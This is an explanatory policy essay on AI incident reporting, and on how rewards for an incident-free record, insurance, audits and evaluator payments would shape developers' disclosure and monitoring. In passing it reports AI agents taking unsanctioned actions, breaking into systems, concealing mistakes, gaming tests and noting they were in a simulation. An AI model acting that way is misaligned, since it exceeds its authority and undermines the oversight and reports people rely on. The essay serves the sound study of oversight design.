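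The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, include expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that they would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and protect contractors and former employees who speak up. None of this is law yet, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. The shorter deadline is probably the least important of these changes, because it does not affect incidents that a developer has missed or judged not reportable.

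### Narrow or broad?

The argument for a narrow definition is that it is easy to apply, since a company's lawyers and the state will rarely disagree about whether someone has died. Industry groups found even the present law too loose. In Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association complained of "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" that would burden developers without adequately improving safety.

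He had a point about the fourth clause. Two honest people could disagree about whether a model's behaviour was "deceptive" or whether the increase in risk was "material", and a developer with something to lose will tend to decide in its own favour. A broad definition would create the same problem in many more cases. If developers had to report every action beyond an agent's authority, the 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of AISI's trials might count as 19 incidents, ten or one.

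Broad definitions also produce more reports. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a month and exceeded their authority in one of every thousand, there would be 1,000 reports a month, many of them trivial. That volume could be manageable, since NASA handles ten times as many aviation reports for about $3 million a year, although working out what an agent did from its logs may take longer than reading a pilot's account.

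Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called it a mistake to settle for this narrower law after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill. On incident reporting, the events of 2026 support his view. A law that covers only injuries and catastrophes leaves the state without reports of their precursors, which have so far been much more common with AI. The drawback of a broader law is that developers and officials will argue about how to classify incidents, as employers and OSHA have argued for decades about what counts as first aid.

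OSHA reduced those arguments by listing treatments, and AI law could do something similar by listing observable events. Whether an agent entered a computer system without permission is mostly a question of fact, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgment. Such a list would have covered the events at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests without anyone having to forecast a disaster.

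Mandatory reporting would still miss a model that hides its mistakes, because nobody can define that behavior as precisely as a break-in. European aviation handles hard-to-define cases through a second, voluntary channel that protects the person who reports. In June 2025, California's expert group recommended a system similar to aviation's, in which developers must report and users may, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The Legislature created both channels but left out the waiver of penalties that American pilots get for reporting their own mistakes.

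## What paying AI developers for an incident-free record would do

No government or insurer appears to pay AI developers for going a year without a recorded incident, and nobody seems to have published a proposal for it. But people have proposed other ways to pay for AI safety, and a reward for a clean record could easily be added to one of them, for instance as a discount on an insurance premium or extra points in a government tender.

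### Existing proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a 25% tax credit for research on AI safety and security. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would require a developer to spend more on this research than the year before, publish its findings except for sensitive details, and keep a public safety policy. A developer that raised its safety budget from $100 million to $140 million would get $10 million if the credit covers only the increase, or $35 million if it covers the whole budget. The credit doesn't depend on the number of incidents, so it gives developers no reason to hide them, but taxpayers would subsidize the research whether or not it made anything safer.

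Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), economists at the German research institute ZEW, propose in *Safe AI Made in the EU* that the EU pay for results instead. It would set safety milestones, such as a level of factual accuracy, and pay the first developer whose model reaches each one. Before the EU paid, testers would try hard to make the model misbehave. The milestones would also require useful performance, because otherwise a model that generates nothing would be the safest.

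Insurance comes closest to a clean-record reward, since an insurer can charge a developer more after a claim, as motor insurers do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan written with people from insurers, AI companies and universities, recommends giving past claims little weight. AI agents improve so fast that last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. The plan proposes basing premiums partly on a system's test scores and safeguards. It also recommends that insurers pool incident data and consider requiring a forensic report before paying a major claim.

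*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites other market-based ideas, including private regulators, tax policy and shared liability, but does not describe any of them as a reward for a clean record. Although Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, he concedes that insurers have sometimes encouraged customers to hide information.

### A $50 million bonus

Suppose a government offers an AI developer $50 million for each calendar year without a reportable incident. In March, its staff discover that one of its agents has broken into another company's server. The injured worker's inequality needs another term here, because the developer would lose more than the bonus by reporting. Let D be the cost of disclosure, such as legal fees, lost customers and months of answering investigators. Reporting pays when

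v + qS ≥ B + D

Let v be $10 million (goodwill from regulators and help with the repair), D $30 million and S, the penalty if someone exposes a hidden incident, $200 million. These figures are invented. The lowest detection rate at which reporting pays is (B + D − v) / S:

| Bonus (B) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| $50 million | 35% |
| $100 million | 60% |
| $180 million | 100% |

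A developer that sees a 20% chance of exposure would do better financially to report the break-in if there were no bonus, but to keep quiet if there were one. Every extra $10 million in bonus raises the chance of exposure needed to make reporting worthwhile by five percentage points. The $200 million penalty may also be too high an estimate, because California's fine for failing to report is at most $1 million. The rest would have to come from lawsuits and business lost over the cover-up.

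The assumption that disclosure is costly is easier to justify. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that companies rarely share incidents with the public database he founded because plaintiffs' lawyers hope to obtain frank written accounts of harm through legal discovery. In that process, each side in a lawsuit must hand over documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly two thousand similar suits were waiting. An AI developer could reasonably fear similar liability.

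The government could demand the bonus back from any developer it catches hiding an incident. Repaying it once adds $50 million to the penalty and lowers the required detection rate from 35% to 28%. Stone & Webster, which hid injuries at TVA's nuclear plants, had to repay double its bonuses, and the same rule here would lower the rate to about 23%. The rate would return to 10% only if the developer had to repay ten times the bonus.

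As with a crew's all-or-nothing bonus, the first report would forfeit the reward, leaving the developer nothing more to lose by reporting other incidents. The required detection rate would fall back to 10% until January, and the developer would have a reason to publish everything else it was unsure about. Outsiders might see the burst of reports and conclude that its systems had suddenly become dangerous.

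### When the bonus buys prevention

The usual argument for paying AI developers for an incident-free record is that it would make them more careful. According to the economics of self-reporting, whether it does depends on how often incidents are detected.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked what a regulator gains by letting people report the harm they cause. A regulator might oversee 100 factories, 30 of which have spilled chemicals. It inspects each factory with a 10% probability, at $1 million an inspection, and fines the polluters it catches $50 million. Its inspections cost $10 million on average. Now it lets any polluter report itself and pay $5 million, the same as its expected fine. All 30 do so, and the regulator only has to inspect 10% of the other 70, for $7 million on average. Deterrence stays the same because no polluter's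 expected cost has changed.

In their model, a party reports only if the certain cost of reporting is no higher than the expected cost of hiding, which is the detection rate times the penalty. For the AI developer, the certain cost is B + D − v. A clean-record reward raises this cost and leaves the expected cost of hiding unchanged, so it does the opposite of what they recommend.

Their model also shows how much the reward encourages prevention. Someone deciding whether to risk causing harm will look at whichever is cheaper, reporting or hiding. With the same invented figures, and no repayment of the bonus, an incident costs the developer the following amounts:

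| Detection rate | Cost of an incident, no bonus | Cost with a $50 million bonus | Reported with the bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $20 million | No |
| 20% | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| 35% | $20 million | $70 million | Yes |
| 70% | $20 million | $70 million | Yes |

At a detection rate of 10%, the bonus gives the developer no more reason to prevent incidents than before, because the developer can collect it by hiding them, and the public loses the incident reports. At 20%, the developer has twice as much reason to be careful but still hides incidents. The government gets both the extra care and the reports only when the detection rate is at least 35%.

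A government might accept the trade in the second row if prevention worked well and the reports taught people little. But to tell which row it was in, it would need to know the detection rate, which it can't calculate because it can't count the hidden incidents. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that whoever causes harm knows it. Most factories know when they have spilled chemicals, but an AI developer may have to search millions of records to find out whether it has caused harm.

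### Which events would disappear first

Misuse, near misses and model failures differ mainly in who besides the developer can see them. The last column of the next table gives v + qS − D, the largest bonus at which the developer would still report. The figures are again invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Event | v | D | q | S | Largest bonus at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
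| Near miss: an agent tries to break into a website and fails | 5 | 4 | 2% | 50 | 2 |
| Model failure in training: a model conceals its mistakes | 6 | 5 | 3% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Misuse: a user plans a fraud and the developer closes the account | 8 | 15 | 10% | 150 | 8 |
| Model failure outside: an agent breaks into another company | 10 | 30 | 70% | 200 | 120 |

Without a bonus, the developer would report all four incidents. With a bonus of $5 million, it would not report the first two, and with $10 million it would not report the misuse either. With $50 million it would report only the break-in, which the victim would probably have announced anyway.

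If AI developers were paid for an incident-free record, near misses would be the first incidents to go unreported, as in a factory, because they leave no victim to complain. A model concealing its mistakes in training is nearly as hard to notice. Either could be an early sign of something much worse, so the order in which incidents drop out of the reports has little to do with their importance.

Misuse is a little harder to hide. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a $25.6 million financial scam and the planning of attacks with explosives. In cases like these, police may find the conversation on a suspect's laptop. But if the developer spots the plot early and closes the account, its own logs may hold the only evidence. A count of misuse would also penalize developers for catching it. A developer that catches 1,000 fraudsters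 would have a worse record than one that catches none, although the second may have more fraudsters among its users.

The order could change with different numbers. Some developers may like publishing cases of misuse, because the user is to blame and the company looks alert. D would then be small or negative, and these developers might keep publishing misuse reports even if the bonus were fairly large.

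A government could avoid discouraging reports of near misses by not counting them against the bonus. If it used California's definition of a critical safety incident, hardly any incidents would count. OpenAI would probably have earned the bonus for 2026, since the state decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. Leaving out near misses would also give developers a reason to describe a minor break-in as a failed attempt.

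### The cheapest way to a clean record

A developer can also improve its chance of winning the bonus by monitoring less, without hiding anything. Suppose its agents cause three incidents a year, each visible in one record that nobody outside will see. A monitor that reads a random half of the records has a 12.5% chance of missing all three. The chance rises to 51% if it reads a fifth and 86% if it reads a twentieth. Cutting the share read from half to a fifth therefore adds about $19 million to the expected bonus and lowers the cost of monitoring. If the monitor misses all three incidents, the $200 million penalty doesn't apply, because the developer concealed nothing it knew about.

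Legal scholars have long worried about a similar problem with company crime. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, is an early treatment. Coffee (2022) summarises the argument that harsh penalties lead companies to monitor less and spend less on compliance, partly because discovering and reporting a crime becomes far more expensive. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties might discourage professional firms from monitoring for misconduct, contrary to the common belief that the threat of ruin keeps firms honest. Losing a bonus is milder than a conviction, but it also penalises a company for finding and reporting its own problems.

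The bonus would probably discourage monitoring most among honest developers, whose monitoring the public could trust. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of exposing an incident, and exposure costs a developer $60 million if it didn't know about the incident. Not knowing then costs $6 million on average. A developer that reports everything it finds loses $20 million per incident without the bonus and $70 million with it. Finding the incident is therefore worthwhile only if the repair saves more than $14 million without the bonus, or more than $64 million with it. A developer willing to hide what it finds never loses more than $20 million, so the bonus gives it no reason to stop looking.

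The payer could make a minimum level of monitoring a condition of the bonus, and much of the technology exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use, and found that companies already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But the ratings hold only if the company deploying the system cooperates. A developer with $50 million at stake also has little reason to monitor more than the rule requires.

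Record-keeping rules have the same weakness. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short to capture a compromise that builds up slowly. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs must show which tools an agent used, what it wrote to its memory or which tasks it passed to other agents. A developer could follow these rules fully and still be unable to reconstruct how an incident happened.

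McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and let their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This would make products safer and is sensible advice for a company that might be sued. But anyone paying for an incident-free record could not check the company's best knowledge of its own failures, because it would stay inside the company.

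### Paying for reports and protecting those who make them

If the problem is that reporting costs money, a government could pay for reports. A fee raises v, and for small failures it wouldn't need to be large. But developers could pad their reports to collect more fees. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested agents under permissive conditions, the agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of trials. At $1 million per verified case, a developer could run 1,000 such trials and collect about $80 million for reports that were true but mostly worthless. The government could pay only for new kinds of failure, but someone would have to judge which failures are new, and the developer would argue that all of them are.

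*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggests rewarding companies that report with earlier or fuller access to everyone else's reports instead of cash. Companies that refuse to share their own reports in redacted form would not get this access. This reward is cheaper than cash and harder to exploit, because companies that send junk reports make the shared data less useful to themselves. Still, a developer could share dull cases, withhold the embarrassing ones and read its rivals' reports.

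Protection from penalties affects D instead. Kaplow and Shavell's result suggests how generous it should be. With a 10% detection rate and a $200 million penalty, a developer that reports an incident should pay $20 million in total, a 90% discount. If the government could waive every cost, including lawsuits, a developer could gain immunity by filing a form, and an incident would cost it nothing and even earn it $10 million in goodwill. Southwest Airlines showed a related danger when it reported its missed inspections, won leniency and kept flying the planes.

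In practice, a government can lower D by promising not to fine a developer, but customers can still leave and victims can still sue. If it also took away the victims' right to sue, it would be encouraging reports at the victims' expense.

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power and medicine, and found that a single system rarely succeeds at both teaching lessons and holding people to account. The two goals require opposite designs, since people won't volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest building separate systems. For AI, that could mean mandatory reports of serious harm to a regulator and voluntary reports of everything else to an organization that can't impose penalties.

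For the second role, Croxton and colleagues propose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate AI developers. They estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. Trout and colleagues also want a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. McGregor proposes that governments start with security incidents only, because companies and agencies are already used to sharing those. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and set out a path towards federal reporting, beginning with voluntary measures.

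NIST might not stay neutral in the way NASA has. Croxton and colleagues say NIST staff might pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution against companies that came forward. A developer's lawyer would advise against reporting because of that possibility. NASA, by contrast, passes on a pilot's name only if the report describes a crime or an accident. NIST also wouldn't be neutral if the $50 million depended on how many reports it held, because reporting to NIST could then lose a developer the bonus, however kindly NIST treated the people who reported.

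### Letting outsiders look

Another remedy raises q rather than lowering D. If outside auditors read a random 35% of an agent's records and recognised every incident in them, that alone would raise the detection rate to the level the $50 million bonus requires. The developer would also gain less by no longer looking for incidents, provided the records exist.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes such audits, in which auditors would see a company's training processes, governance records and internal-only systems, and would interview its staff. The plan has four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a developer determined to win a bonus could still mislead the best auditors available.

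If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, one who finds an incident costs the client $50 million and may not be hired again. The man who classified injuries for TVA's contractor worked under much the same arrangement. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urge work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith.

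Several sources of reports work better than one, as in aviation. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, and at least ten others added cases or details. But a bird leaves a mark on the plane, while an AI agent that fails to break into a website may leave nothing an outsider would recognise. More channels would therefore help least with the events that a bonus would remove from the record first.

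### Paying the evaluators instead

The government could instead pay the people who check developers for safety, whatever the developers' records. The obvious way is to pay them a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to show why this can fail.

In their model, private evaluators first decide whether to invest in good detection tools. AI companies observe that choice and then decide whether to be safe. The result depends on companies that behave safely only when the evaluator has invested. If the evaluator is paid by bounty, it catches none of these companies after investing and earns nothing. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

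They recommend paying every evaluator a fixed sum and taking it back if the evaluator fails to catch a company it should have caught. They call these vigilant incentives. In the main example, careful evaluation costs 1 unit more than careless evaluation, the government pays 1.2 units, and a careless evaluator detects nothing. Facing companies that are safe only when watched, the evaluators earn:

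| Scheme | Careful evaluator | Careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment unless it misses something | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the second scheme, evaluators do better by being careful as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost. In a simulation of 50 evaluators and 50 companies that copied whatever had worked for others, many but not all of the evaluators stayed careful.

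The scheme only works if the government can discover what an evaluator missed, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. They add that evaluators might collude with companies and that nobody knows in advance how much evaluators would detect. Paying evaluators unless something turns up is also a clean-record reward. An evaluator that realises in June that it overlooked a break-in in January would lose its money by admitting it, and the developer would be glad to help it stay quiet. Paying evaluators instead of developers means the developer no longer earns anything for silence, but it creates a smaller conflict of interest for the people whose job is to look for incidents. It seems the better arrangement, as long as somebody else occasionally repeats the evaluators' work.

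### Where paying for outcomes could work

Outcome payments have a stronger case than the bonus example suggests. A tax credit pays for effort, so the government has to decide which efforts qualify. A payment for results leaves that choice to the developer, who usually knows more than any official about which safeguard will work. The government also pays nothing if the results don't come. Rehse and colleagues cite pneumococcal vaccines, which governments encouraged by guaranteeing a price for any that worked.

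Their milestones avoid most of the problems of a clean-record reward because someone other than the developer measures the result. A developer can't improve a test score by keeping quiet, just as a worker can't lower the lead in his blood by not reporting it. But a developer can train its model for the test. Rehse and colleagues give the example of a developer paid for avoiding certain keywords, whose model learns to say the same unsafe things in other words. Varied and hostile testing makes this harder. Such testing helps less with a model that can detect when it is being tested, and Anthropic's models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation.

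An outcome payment could also work for incidents that outsiders are bound to notice. At a 70% detection rate, the $50 million bonus more than tripled the developer's incentive to prevent an incident, and the developer still reported it. Severe incidents are rare, though, so the government would mostly be paying for luck. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of a severe incident each year and could halve it. Doing so raises the expected bonus from $45 million to $47.5 million, so the government spends $47.5 million a year to create an incentive worth $2.5 million. A $50 million fine for each incident creates the same incentive, and the government pays nothing in years without an incident.

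The bonus is therefore hard to justify unless a fine won't work. A customer can't fine its supplier, although it can write a deduction into the contract. A small developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the damage it could do.

Insurance deals with that problem differently, by making the developer pay in advance for the risk of a disaster. Trout argues for a narrow legal duty to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer owned by the few big developers it covers. Catastrophes are hard to conceal, so tying premiums to them would do little to suppress reports. The mutual's members would also share the losses from each other's catastrophes, which would give them a reason to check each other's safety. Because catastrophes are so rare, the mutual would have to base premiums on tests and inspections.

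Routine insurance is riskier for the incident record. A developer whose premium rises after each claim would settle small complaints privately, perhaps with a promise of silence, just as a driver pays for his own dent to keep his premium down. Large losses encourage disclosure to the insurer, because a developer that wants $80 million has to explain what happened, and the insurer could require a forensic report before paying. Ideally, premiums should depend on test results and safeguards, and small claims should not affect them.

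### How far the aviation comparison holds

Most of these proposals borrow from aviation, but AI lacks some of what makes aviation's reporting work, starting with a large number of possible reporters. NASA can make a pilot's report anonymous by removing the name, because thousands of other pilots could have filed it. In AI, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If someone had anonymously reported in July 2026 that a swarm of agents had attacked a model-hosting platform, readers would have known which company the report came from.

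Developers also compete on the knowledge their incident reports would contain. A developer that explains how its monitor failed may save a competitor months of work, whereas a pilot who warns others about a confusing chart loses nothing by helping a rival airline land safely. Trout notes that one AI disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, so developers do share an interest in each other's safety, but each would prefer that the others did the reporting.

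Lawsuits also matter more in AI than in aviation. The FAA's waiver does not cover accidents, so a report that earns it usually describes an event that hurt nobody and left little to sue over. Many of the AI incidents worth learning from harmed someone who could sue. McGregor wants the AI field to adopt aviation's view that a first failure is a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish, but a regulator that adopts this view can't make courts follow it.

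American pilots report incidents partly to avoid having their certificates suspended. AI engineers need no licence, so the government has no comparable penalty to waive when they report. Their employer, however, can dismiss them or enforce a contract against them. Croxton and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid staff to criticise the company, and they want legal protection for employees who report credible threats. Engineers may also own shares in the company, in which case they would benefit if it won a $50 million bonus by not reporting an incident.
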